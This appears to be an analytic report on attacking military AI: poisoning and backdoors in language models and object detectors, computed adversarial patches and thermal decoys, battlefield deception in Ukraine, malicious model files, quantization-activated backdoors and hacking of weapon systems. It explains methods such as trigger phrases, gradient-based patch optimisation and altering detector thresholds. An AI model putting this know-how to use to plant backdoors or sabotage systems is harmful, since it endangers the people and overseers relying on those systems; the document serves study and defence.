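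These findings suggest why text may be easier to poison than pictures. A trigger phrase is the same string of characters every time, while a painted mark changes with distance, angle and light, so a detector needs many examples to learn to recognize it. A tank with a painted trigger also still has tracks and a gun, which the detector has learned from thousands of clean pictures to associate with tanks. A meaningless trigger phrase gives a language model no such evidence against the wrong output. One poisoned document also gives the model hundreds of wrong fragments to learn from, whereas a poisoned picture may contain a single false label.

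This explanation is plausible but untested. The Dutch team and both 2026 studies set the share of poisoned images. None of them held the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones, as the language experiment did with text. These studies used high rates but did not search for the minimum, so an attacker with a better method might need much less. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks on simple image classifiers already work at lower rates, and would be much more dangerous if adapted to detectors.

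### Four ways into a military model

Public datasets are an attacker's most accessible route. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that an adversary may not need to break into a classified network if it can corrupt a public resource that the classified system depends on. This route is realistic for text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of one common training collection, more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

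Large image collections are harder to poison this way, because an attacker can't easily replace a third of a collection that thousands of people have already downloaded. Small military datasets are more exposed, because a developer searching the web for a rare missile launcher may find only a few hundred pictures. An attacker who posts 200 altered ones could supply much of that class. The developer would probably label the pictures, however, so the attacker would need a clean-label method.

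The question of how much data to corrupt does not arise when the attacker supplies a pretrained model, because the supplier controls all of the training. The 2026 attacks on detectors worked best when the attacker had this control. A backdoor may also survive when the customer adapts the model. After Dunnett and colleagues retrained their poisoned traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the detectors still missed more than 40% of marked signs in most cases. Scanning a downloaded detector for backdoors is also difficult. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods built for image classifiers assume one label per picture, and that one of the few scanners made for detectors fails when the attack does not target a specific pair of true and false classes.

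In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The committees warned that such a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without disclosing its origin. They also found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A backdoor could be one such difference.

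The committees' main examples are commercial. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. None of the five headline findings in the committees' report alleges that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor, although the report also has a classified annex. The report recommends barring these models from federal contract work, which would keep them out of military products if contractors could trace where their components came from. The public case is therefore based on opportunity and motive rather than evidence of an attack, though that may be reason enough to choose another supplier for a weapon.

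Labelling contractors have direct access to the answers a model learns from. Souly and colleagues note that hostile people could infiltrate the outside firms that supply fine-tuning data, but say researchers have studied this route less. At one image a minute, a dishonest labeller could mislabel 250 images in about four hours, but 1.5 million would take 25,000 hours. One insider could therefore attack a large collection only if a small number of examples is enough or the target is rare. The insider might not have to alter any pictures, because labelling every truck with a certain kind of net as a civilian car would use the net as a trigger. A second person who independently labelled the same pictures could expose this.

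The fourth route is to stage scenes for the enemy's cameras. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put physical patches on vehicles or buildings that it expects the enemy to film. A drone that films such a scene for five minutes at one frame a second yields 300 frames, but they would look nearly alike, and the enemy might discard them. The enemy's labellers would also label a tank with a patch as a tank, which would train the model to recognise it. The attacker would therefore need an attack that works with correct labels, like the one that places the pattern where there is no object. Dunnett and colleagues found that this attack made the model miss 32 to 38% of objects in its original form, and 55 to 80% when they varied the pattern's size in training. These were digital tests on everyday pictures, in which the attacker could choose which images to change.

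Pretrained models look like the most serious route for attacking detectors, because a malicious supplier can use the strongest known methods. Public text may be the easiest route into language models used for planning or intelligence. Staged scenes fit military conditions best, but have the least evidence to support them.

### Poisoning as a weapon of states

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. The post appeared on the Lieber Institute's law blog at West Point and presents his own views, not official policy.

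Conti proposes that American agencies poison the training data of rivals' models under the US law on covert action, which requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. The agencies could then act in peacetime, before a model reaches the battlefield. Poisoned enemy drones might, for example, fail to recognise American vehicles. He considers a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme the most effective way in, though also the most difficult and risky. He argues that poisoning takes few resources from the attacker but many from the defender, who has to check everything. Even the suspicion of poisoning could help, because commanders who distrust their software would go back to slower human judgement.

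Conti also acknowledges that rivals could retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A corrupted weapon might kill civilians, and the rival could blame the United States. Poisoning could also damage trust in AI around the world. Its effect is uncertain because false data only makes errors more likely, and a rival might keep using a damaged system that still destroys things. Conti argues that protecting American troops still justifies poisoning if lawyers and commanders control it closely.

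To limit civilian harm, he wants planners to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers intended their models to report military trucks when a patch was present, but the models also reported them in pictures without the patch. One of the three classes in the picture collection was civilian cars, so in a weapon, an error of this kind could turn an operation meant to protect American tanks into attacks on motorists. A more precise backdoor might avoid this, but the attacker could rarely check, because it would not have the rival's finished model to test.

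Ukrainian developers retrain their models continually, so a backdoor planted in peacetime might also fade before it was needed, as the language-switching backdoor did under clean training. Conti prefers an insider partly because that person could keep adding poisoned data. He says such access is "not hypothetical" and cites the many Chinese AI students who stay in the United States after their doctorates. This shows that recruitment might be possible, but not that a recruit could reach a weapon's training data or that the poisoning would work.

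### No publicly confirmed military case

No government or researcher has publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned the training data of a military system in use. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the four main cases in Hershkovitz's study are all civilian. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, placed material where language models may pick it up. The other two cases come from research. One involves Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and the other involves a model for dosing the drug warfarin.

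Hershkovitz also describes how poisoned models could miss enemy forces or cause attacks on friendly ones, but supports this with arguments and laboratory work. In one example, researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a model read it as a speed limit sign. The models in the cited experiment had not been poisoned, so it is evidence for evasion attacks rather than poisoning.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. An army that discovered an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would the attacker. Many victims might never find out. When Maven's detection scores fell in Ukraine, snow and unfamiliar targets were enough to explain the drop, and new images helped. Poisoning could cause a similar drop, and retraining might fix the model before anyone looked for another cause.

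## Do physical patterns and decoys fool military AI in the field?

An enemy who cannot reach a model's training data can still change the scene in front of its camera. Researchers have printed patterns that greatly lowered a detector's confidence score for a car, and one that drew small consumer drones into a crash. These patterns often fail when the distance, angle or model changes. In Ukraine, reporters and soldiers describe simpler tricks, such as striped paint, mannequins, dummy launchers and decoy drones. Some of these may be aimed at AI, but none of the reports measures how often they fool it.

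### How an attacker computes a pattern

A detector turns pixel values into scores. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient for an image and then shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error. In the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest evasion attacks, the altered image is

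*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), *y*))

Here ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and *ε* is the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each pixel value goes up or down by exactly *ε*.

Tiny changes to an image can change a model's answer because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If changing each value raises the score of a wrong answer by 0.001, all the changes together raise it by about 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06.

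An army that wants to hide a real truck can't adjust every pixel in the enemy's video. Its pattern covers only part of the picture and has to work in every frame. Researchers therefore look for the pattern *δ* that gives the lowest average value of

*s*(*A*(*x*, *δ*, *t*))

where *A* pastes the pattern into image *x* under conditions *t*, such as a certain distance, rotation and brightness, and *s* is the detector's score for a vehicle. They calculate gradients for many images and conditions, and change the pattern in whatever direction helps most on average. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In one of their digital tests, a moderate smoothness penalty raised the average cut in the detector's score from 33% to 81%.

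Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked a segmentation model, which marks each pixel of a picture as vehicle or background. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated overhead pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single pattern meant for every picture succeeded on 58% of them, and on 42% when it also had to be printable. A published picture of a vehicle vanishing completely may therefore show a pattern that works only on that picture.

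### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack computed on a stand-in model can transfer to the target, probably because the two models' gradients partly agree, and partial agreement can be enough. In the example above, suppose the models agree on the right direction for only 60% of the pixel values. The helpful changes then outnumber the harmful ones by about 614, which still moves the target's score by about 0.6, ten times as much as random noise would.

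In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much an attacker's knowledge of the target model matters. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The target model classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then altered pictures with the fast gradient sign method, calculating the changes from either the target model itself or a stand-in.

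| What the attacker has | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including its weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the model was nearly useless in every case. Complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the model's accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%.

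These numbers probably overstate how well attacks transfer between military models. The attacker could alter every pixel, and the researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the stand-in may have been very similar to the target. In Shrestha's simulations, a single printable decal succeeded in about 15% of cases against the segmentation model used to compute it. Against two models not used in its design, it succeeded in about 2% and 78% of cases, although the more vulnerable model was an outlier. An army that cannot test its pattern on the enemy's model would not know which result to expect.

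### The Jeep test and the problem of distance

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors. The patches cut detection to nearly zero in digital images, but in the drone footage they disrupted the detectors only below roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

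Even at 100 feet, the detectors in the published examples marked the Jeep as two objects rather than missing it. That might mislead someone counting vehicles, but a drone could still attack either half. The detectors were also poorly suited to the scene, since none had a class for Jeeps and one often classified the Jeep as a building. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of distance than about how a detector trained on the enemy's vehicles would perform.

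Decals work less well from farther away because the camera captures less of their detail. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a two-metre decal made of 256 dots in each direction. If one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel blends about seven dots in each direction into one colour. In their simulations of nearly overhead views, the decal's success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 18% at 30–40 metres, 7% at 40–50 metres and 4% above 50 metres. Across all altitudes, the success rate was 29% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when it looked more than 60 degrees away from vertical.

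The sharp drop near 30 metres matches RAND's result partly by coincidence, because the limit depends on the camera and the size of the pattern. Woo and Lee report that patches still worked at 40 and 60 metres. They credit their physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the flights may be older than their paper. The test used three real cars, with the camera on a tall building or a drone. A roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres reduced the detector's average score to between 20 and 34% of its normal value in a side street, and to between 21 and 75% in a car park.

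These percentages show the detector's score relative to its normal value, not how often the attack succeeded. If the detector normally gave a car a score of 0.9 and reported anything above 0.5, a reduction to 20% would hide the car, but a reduction to 75% would leave it detected, at about 0.68. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3.

Strips of pattern laid around the car worked best in digital tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. An army that chose its camouflage by digital tests alone could pick the wrong design.

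Some apparent success also comes from covering part of the vehicle. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random patch on the roof cut the detector's score by 29%, while a computed patch cut it by 73%. Shrestha and colleagues found that their computed decals did at most 2.6 percentage points better than ordinary decals of the same size against any of four object detectors. Without this comparison, a high success rate is weak evidence that the computed pattern itself works, because an army could get much of the same effect by covering part of the vehicle with a tarpaulin.

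Shrestha's team also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attacks at the intended range succeeded. With so few trials, this shows only that the true success rate was probably below about 13%. The simulation had predicted 12%, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a gap between simulation and reality. It also applies only to models, not to real trucks outdoors.

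### Would a few bad frames give the vehicle away?

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an excellent patch could not hide a moving vehicle from video for long. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works 99% of the time fails on average in one frame every 3.3 seconds, which they say is enough for a clever program to track the vehicle. The 99% is an assumption in the attacker's favour. The calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as a note in the study acknowledges.

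This second assumption is doubtful, because neighbouring frames show almost the same thing. Suppose a drone flies 500 metres towards a truck at 20 metres a second, which takes 25 seconds and produces 750 frames. In the table, the patch's average success stays at 99%, but the grouping of its failures varies. The table also shows the chance of three consecutive detections, because some drones may need several in a row before they lock on.

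| How failures occur | At least one detection | Three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 99.95% | 0.07% |
| In whole seconds, with all 30 frames alike | 22% | 22% |
| On whole approaches, with all 750 frames alike | 1% | 1% |

If failures are independent, the drone almost certainly detects the truck at least once but almost never three times in a row. If failures last a whole second, it detects the truck less often, but for long enough to lock on. RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds therefore doesn't show by itself that the drone could track the truck. That depends on how the failures are grouped and how the tracking software links separate detections.

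The physical tests suggest that failures come in groups. The effect of the Jeep patches depended on altitude, and the effect of Shrestha's decals depended on altitude and angle, which change little from one frame to the next. In the test on model vehicles, one of seven camera positions accounted for most of the average drop in confidence. A surveillance drone circling at a constant height could therefore miss a vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

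RAND's conclusion is more likely to hold if the patch is less reliable. If the patch worked 70% of the time, the drone would almost certainly detect the truck during the 25-second approach, even if all the frames within each second gave the same result. To hide the truck, the patch would have to keep working for the whole approach.

### Small drones attacking at close range

Zhang and colleagues mainly considered long-range surveillance, in which an aircraft at 25,000 feet might look at a target 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, and conclude that this is practical only for targets that rarely move. This conclusion does not directly apply to a small drone that guides itself over its last few hundred metres, because its camera eventually gets close enough to see a patch on a vehicle.

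For example, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view shows a six-metre truck 500 metres away as about 12 pixels long, and a one-metre patch on it as only two pixels wide. The patch is about 10 pixels wide at 100 metres and 48 at 20 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers those last 20 metres in one second. The camera therefore shows a small patch least clearly while the drone is choosing its target, and by the time the patch is clear, the drone may be unable to turn away. A pattern covering the whole truck could work earlier, but it would have to work from the front and sides as well as from above.

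At close range, an attacker might do better to disrupt tracking than detection. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that made the tracking model draw too small a box.

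The researchers tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones, in ten flights each, without knowing how the drones' software worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within nine metres in 60% of flights, close enough to catch with a net gun, but it never crashed. Two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. They normally follow a person from only about two metres away, so they had little room for error.

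The researchers report success rates of up to 100% when the attacker has full knowledge of the tracking model. In those tests, however, a person carried the drone and walked forward until the box regained its original size. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some runs began within net-gun range. The commercial flights had lower success rates but are better evidence of what happens in practice.

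The umbrellas also worked poorly against tracking models they weren't designed for. Xie and colleagues tested this digitally, using a strict score that averages success over many thresholds. Their strongest type of pattern scored 54% on the models it was made for, but only 4% on others. A less aggressive type that happened to resemble a standing person scored 13% on other models. The only printed umbrella that fooled the commercial drones had this human shape. This may be because different trackers all learn what a person looks like but have different flaws.

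The attack worked well at distances under 20 metres and might extend to 30 or 40 metres. It draws the drone nearer, which is the opposite of what a soldier wants if the drone is carrying explosives. A similar pattern could still be useful if it moved the drone's aim from a vehicle to something less valuable, but *FlyTrap* did not test this.

### Radar, infrared and combined sensors

A printed pattern does not show up on radar, so Zhang and colleagues tested corner reflectors, cheap metal objects that send radar waves back towards their source and appear as bright spots in a radar image. They trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when the detector's boxes are accurate and its labels are correct. They then used software to add the echo of a reflector one foot wide to the middle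 of each vehicle.

The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%. This shows that a trick can quickly lose its value if the detector's users notice it and the enemy keeps using it in the same way. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. They also warn that any bright spot may lead the detector's users to send a camera for a closer look.

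Colourful patterns do not work on infrared cameras either, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains. An attacker must create a pattern of warm and cool areas, or use materials that radiate different amounts of heat at the same temperature. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), such patterns need sharp edges, but these tend to blur, and the patterns' temperatures drift. The paper proposes a surface that electrically changes how much heat it radiates without changing its temperature. This might keep a pattern effective as its surroundings change, but a vehicle would need special hardware rather than paint.

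Simpler thermal tricks have worked on civilian systems. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on road vehicles, describes a $5 board of small bulbs that cut an infrared detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. In another evaluation, attackers created heat patterns that a thermal camera's processing exaggerated or suppressed. Mean average precision for pedestrians fell by roughly 50%, and in some real-world tests the detector missed every pedestrian.

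The same attack cut performance by 45% when the detector combined thermal and ordinary cameras. Combining sensors can fail if the system relies too heavily on the one under attack, although Zhang and colleagues had expected several types of sensor to defeat attacks on any one of them. At night, for instance, a system may rely mainly on its thermal camera because the ordinary one picks up almost nothing, so an attacker has to fool only the thermal camera.

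A single object might also work against both visible-light and thermal cameras. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes patterns assembled from a library of about 20 industrial materials, chosen for both their colour and their heat radiation. Its experiments use drone-view datasets, which are closer to the military problem than the road tests are. But the engine, the sun and the weather all change a vehicle's heat pattern, and its crew can control only some of these.

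### Paint, dummies and decoys in Ukraine

RAND's study covered only attempts to hide objects, not decoys, but one of its other tests suggests why armies may prefer simple tricks. A program that recognised speakers of Mandarin from recordings was right 82% of the time. A computed attack reduced this to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The two simpler methods also required no knowledge of the target. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the computed attack had been designed for a different kind of speech model.

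Much of the deception in Ukraine is aimed at people. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call for help from a trench near Pokrovsk, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, soldiers came out of a bunker to check, and a drone's thermal camera showed who held the position. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy weapons placed in plain sight near well-hidden real ones. Drone operators reported this trick, so its target need not have been AI.

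Other decoys are meant to fool radar and the crews who use it. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones alongside armed Shaheds. The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves so strongly that a small foam or wooden drone looks like an armed one. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks are decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, which reverses the cost advantage if it can reach the decoy.

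The same decoys might also waste processing time in software that sorts radar tracks. Maurin calls this a proposal rather than an observed result, and expects a system trained on confirmed decoys to recognise them. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and has a commercial interest in the idea.

The tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked bombers, seen in satellite photographs in 2023, are harder to classify. Observers suggested that they might protect the aircraft from small drones, or change their outline to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored picture. Such image matching is older than trained object detectors, but an unusual outline could confuse both. The photographs do not show what the crews intended or whether the tyres worked.

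Some recent reports describe decoys meant to fool AI. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* that Russian forces were building false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) covers the same tactic, though its summary refers to Russian AI systems, apparently by mistake. A mannequin's soldier-like shape could fool a tired pilot as well as a detector, and the reports do not establish that a drone's software caused it to attack one.

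Striped trucks are the clearest case of a trick aimed at AI. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026), an article for the broadcaster RFE/RL, describes Russian military vehicles painted in vivid stripes that resemble the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. This is a deliberate distribution shift that doesn't require gradients or a copy of the Ukrainian model.

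Humphreys thinks the stripes may work better than many people realise, but he expects any particular design to stop working soon. Once Ukrainian developers have enough pictures of striped trucks, they can add them to the training data. The stripes could then help a detector, because few civilian trucks have them. The article's evidence is expert opinion and photographs, so it is unclear how many attacks the paint has prevented.

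None of these reports describes a pattern computed to fool a particular model, which is consistent with Bastian's 2025 assessment for DARPA that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. There is somewhat better evidence that ordinary camouflage works, because the Aero Center's director has estimated how many targets it hides from automatic targeting.

Armies also have a practical reason to prefer tricks that work on people. Few of the drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 were known to use AI guidance. A pattern that fooled only software would have done nothing against the rest, and a bright one might have helped their pilots spot the target. *VFACamou* (2026), on camouflage that hides soldiers from drones, notes that people can easily spot many patterns designed to fool AI. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tries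 to make vehicle patterns less obvious by using colours and textures from the surroundings. It reports success against unfamiliar detectors and in the physical world, but its method doesn't explicitly model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape or changes in viewpoint. Until patterns that blend in work reliably from many directions, vivid stripes make sense mainly where crews fear software more than human pilots, while nets and dummies can work against both.

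## Can autonomous weapons be hacked like other computers?

Autonomous weapons can be hacked like other computers. Between 2012 and 2017, American test teams took control of weapon systems with simple tools, and in 2026 hackers entered a cloud platform that runs some of the US Air Force's command software. An autonomous weapon has the same kinds of weakness, and it also depends on its model's files and libraries. There is no public case of an intruder changing the model inside a weapon. Most of the evidence comes from weapons not known to use AI and from civilian AI.

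### Changing the software instead of fooling it

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that if attackers have access to the computers, breaking into the AI part of a system is often more practical than attacking its model mathematically. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons complex.

Suppose an enemy wants drones to ignore its trucks. A printed pattern can fool the drones' detector, but it has to go on every truck and, like the patches on RAND's Jeep, may work only at close range. An intruder who can write to the drone's files has easier options, such as changing the confidence threshold above which the detector normally reports an object. The threshold may be a single number in a settings file, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 would hide most trucks from every direction.

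The intruder could also change how the software prepares images. Cameras commonly record brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and many programs divide each value by 255 before passing it to the model. If the intruder changes the divisor to 2,550, the model receives almost black pictures, while the operator's screen may still look normal. Smith and Ingram list this preparation among the steps where an attacker can distort a model's results.

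A test flight would probably expose such crude changes, but an intruder can be more selective. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 study by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who altered the weights of face recognition models so that the models made errors only on particular people. A detector with similar changes might miss one type of vehicle and pass tests on all the others.

Some intruders may try to slow the model down rather than hide anything. A half-second delay matters because a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres in that time. Intruders could also flood the operators with false detections until nobody trusts the model.

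All of this depends on getting access to the drone's software. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting in and always succeeds once inside, the overall chance of success is 2%. A pattern that works one time in ten would be the better choice, because it needs no break-in. Smith and Ingram did not measure either chance. They cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", which is also the source of NIST's example of phishing sites with cropped and blurred images. That example is good evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods, but it does not show that intrusion is easier, because cropping an image is still an evasion attack.

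Ordinary software flaws are also easier to repair than flaws in a model. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse on normal inputs, or may not be possible at all. Its users may therefore leave it running with known weaknesses. The report came out of a 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists. They knew of few attacks on deep learning outside research, but they did not want developers to overlook flaws in models because ordinary software flaws are so common.

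### Malicious code in models and libraries

An attacker without access to a system may get it through a supplier. Developers rarely write all of their AI software themselves, and a model file they download can contain code as well as numbers. Pickle, a common file format for models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions, for example to copy passwords. The model's weights can still be sound, unlike those of a poisoned pretrained model. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and they were still finding some a year later.

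Updating the software doesn't always help. The developers of Keras, a popular AI library, added a safe mode that blocks a similar trick. But Smith and Ingram report that Keras still loads files from older versions in the old, vulnerable way, so an attacker can supply a file in the older format.

Another attack, in late 2022, targeted a test version of PyTorch, one of the main tools for training models. This version needed a package called "torchtriton" from PyTorch's own collection. The attackers uploaded a different package with the same name to the main public collection for Python, which the installation program checked first. Developers who thought they were installing only PyTorch also installed a program that sent out user names, network addresses and files from their home directories. Login details stolen from a weapon developer's computer could provide the access that Smith and Ingram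 assume.

Attackers gain another opportunity when developers shrink a model to fit a drone. Training usually uses 32-bit numbers, but small chips often use 8-bit ones, so developers round the model's weights. Each rounding error is tiny, but an attacker who trains the model can arrange for many of them to push its answers in the same direction. Smith and Ingram cite experiments, some with object detectors, in which this rounding activated hidden behaviour. The full-size model can therefore pass a test while the version on the drone misbehaves. Developers would have to test the compressed version to have a chance of noticing.

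The chip could also be malicious. Smith and Ingram describe hardware Trojans, hidden circuits that could corrupt a model or leak it. A small drone manufacturer could hardly inspect a modern processor for them. The examples in their survey come from research rather than weapons.

### How testers took over American weapons

The best-known public evidence on weapons' vulnerability to hacking is a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. According to CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*, Pentagon testers routinely found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all weapons under development between 2012 and 2017.

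The testers did not need advanced methods. Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* reports that in one case, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. The Intercept (2018) describes teams that exploited badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications, usually without anyone noticing. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data, and another displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert coins to continue.

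According to GAO, weapons are so exposed because computers control nearly all their functions and any exchange of information can give an attacker a way in. Keeping a weapon off the internet helps, but someone can still carry malicious software to it on a USB stick. Many weapons also connect to military networks that carry logistics and personnel data, and some of these connect to contractors' networks. An attacker can therefore start with the least protected system and move towards the weapon.

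In 2015, researchers hacked a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component and moved from there to the internal network that links the car's control units. They could then shut off the engine and control the brakes. A drone could have a similar weakness if the computer that handles its video shares a connection with its autopilot.

The test results could understate the problem. According to HSToday, some programmes had not been tested, and the tests did not cover the full range of threats. FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says* reports that programme officials believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the results. GAO kept the names of the weapons secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any used machine learning.

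### What has been fixed since 2018

Programmes did not always fix known flaws. In one case in the 2018 report, testers found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. The Pentagon had by then begun to issue stricter policies, but HSToday reports that it lacked cybersecurity staff and struggled to share information about vulnerabilities. In a 2021 follow-up, the auditors found that the Pentagon had signed some weapon contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

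Later public audits contain little about weapons. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 business programmes, such as those for pay and supplies. Two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, and four had no plan to adopt "zero trust" by the 2027 deadline. Zero trust means checking every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. These results are better than the 2018 findings on weapons might suggest, but a written plan doesn't show that a system is secure, and results for business software may not apply to weapons.

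Weapon systems come later than ordinary computer networks in the Pentagon's plans for zero-trust security. Slides from its chief information officer (DoW CIO, 2025) set a first target of fiscal 2027 for ordinary networks and a provisional target of 2030 for operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment. The slides list weapon systems as a future area of work, without a date of their own.

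In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons to reduce its staff and drop work not required by law. Some of the remaining staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff could handle the work.

GAO did not name the weapons in its 2018 report, so nobody outside the government can check whether their flaws have been fixed. The public record includes new rules and deadlines, but no report of a test like the two-person one being repeated on the same weapon after repairs.

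### The breach of Cloud One

Weapons increasingly rely on remote computers as well as their own. Air University's *Weapon System Vulnerabilities Introduced by Cloud Environments and Cyber Survivability*, a research topic for Air Force students, warns that this dependence gives attackers more ways in and out. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026).

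Scores of Air Force applications run on Cloud One, which combines computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. One of them gathers air defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. According to one of Reuters' anonymous sources, the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud through which administrators manage the rest. Depending on its permissions, an administrator's account can start and stop machines, copy stored data or add users. The source said the intruders could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or followed shipments of spare parts, but it was unclear whether they had.

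ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the breach to early 2026. Reuters' sources said the Air Force discovered it only about a month before the story appeared, while upgrading the platform. If both are right, the intruders went unnoticed for roughly seven months or more. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief who has criticised the service since resigning in 2021, said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) that the Air Force should detect such intrusions in minutes.

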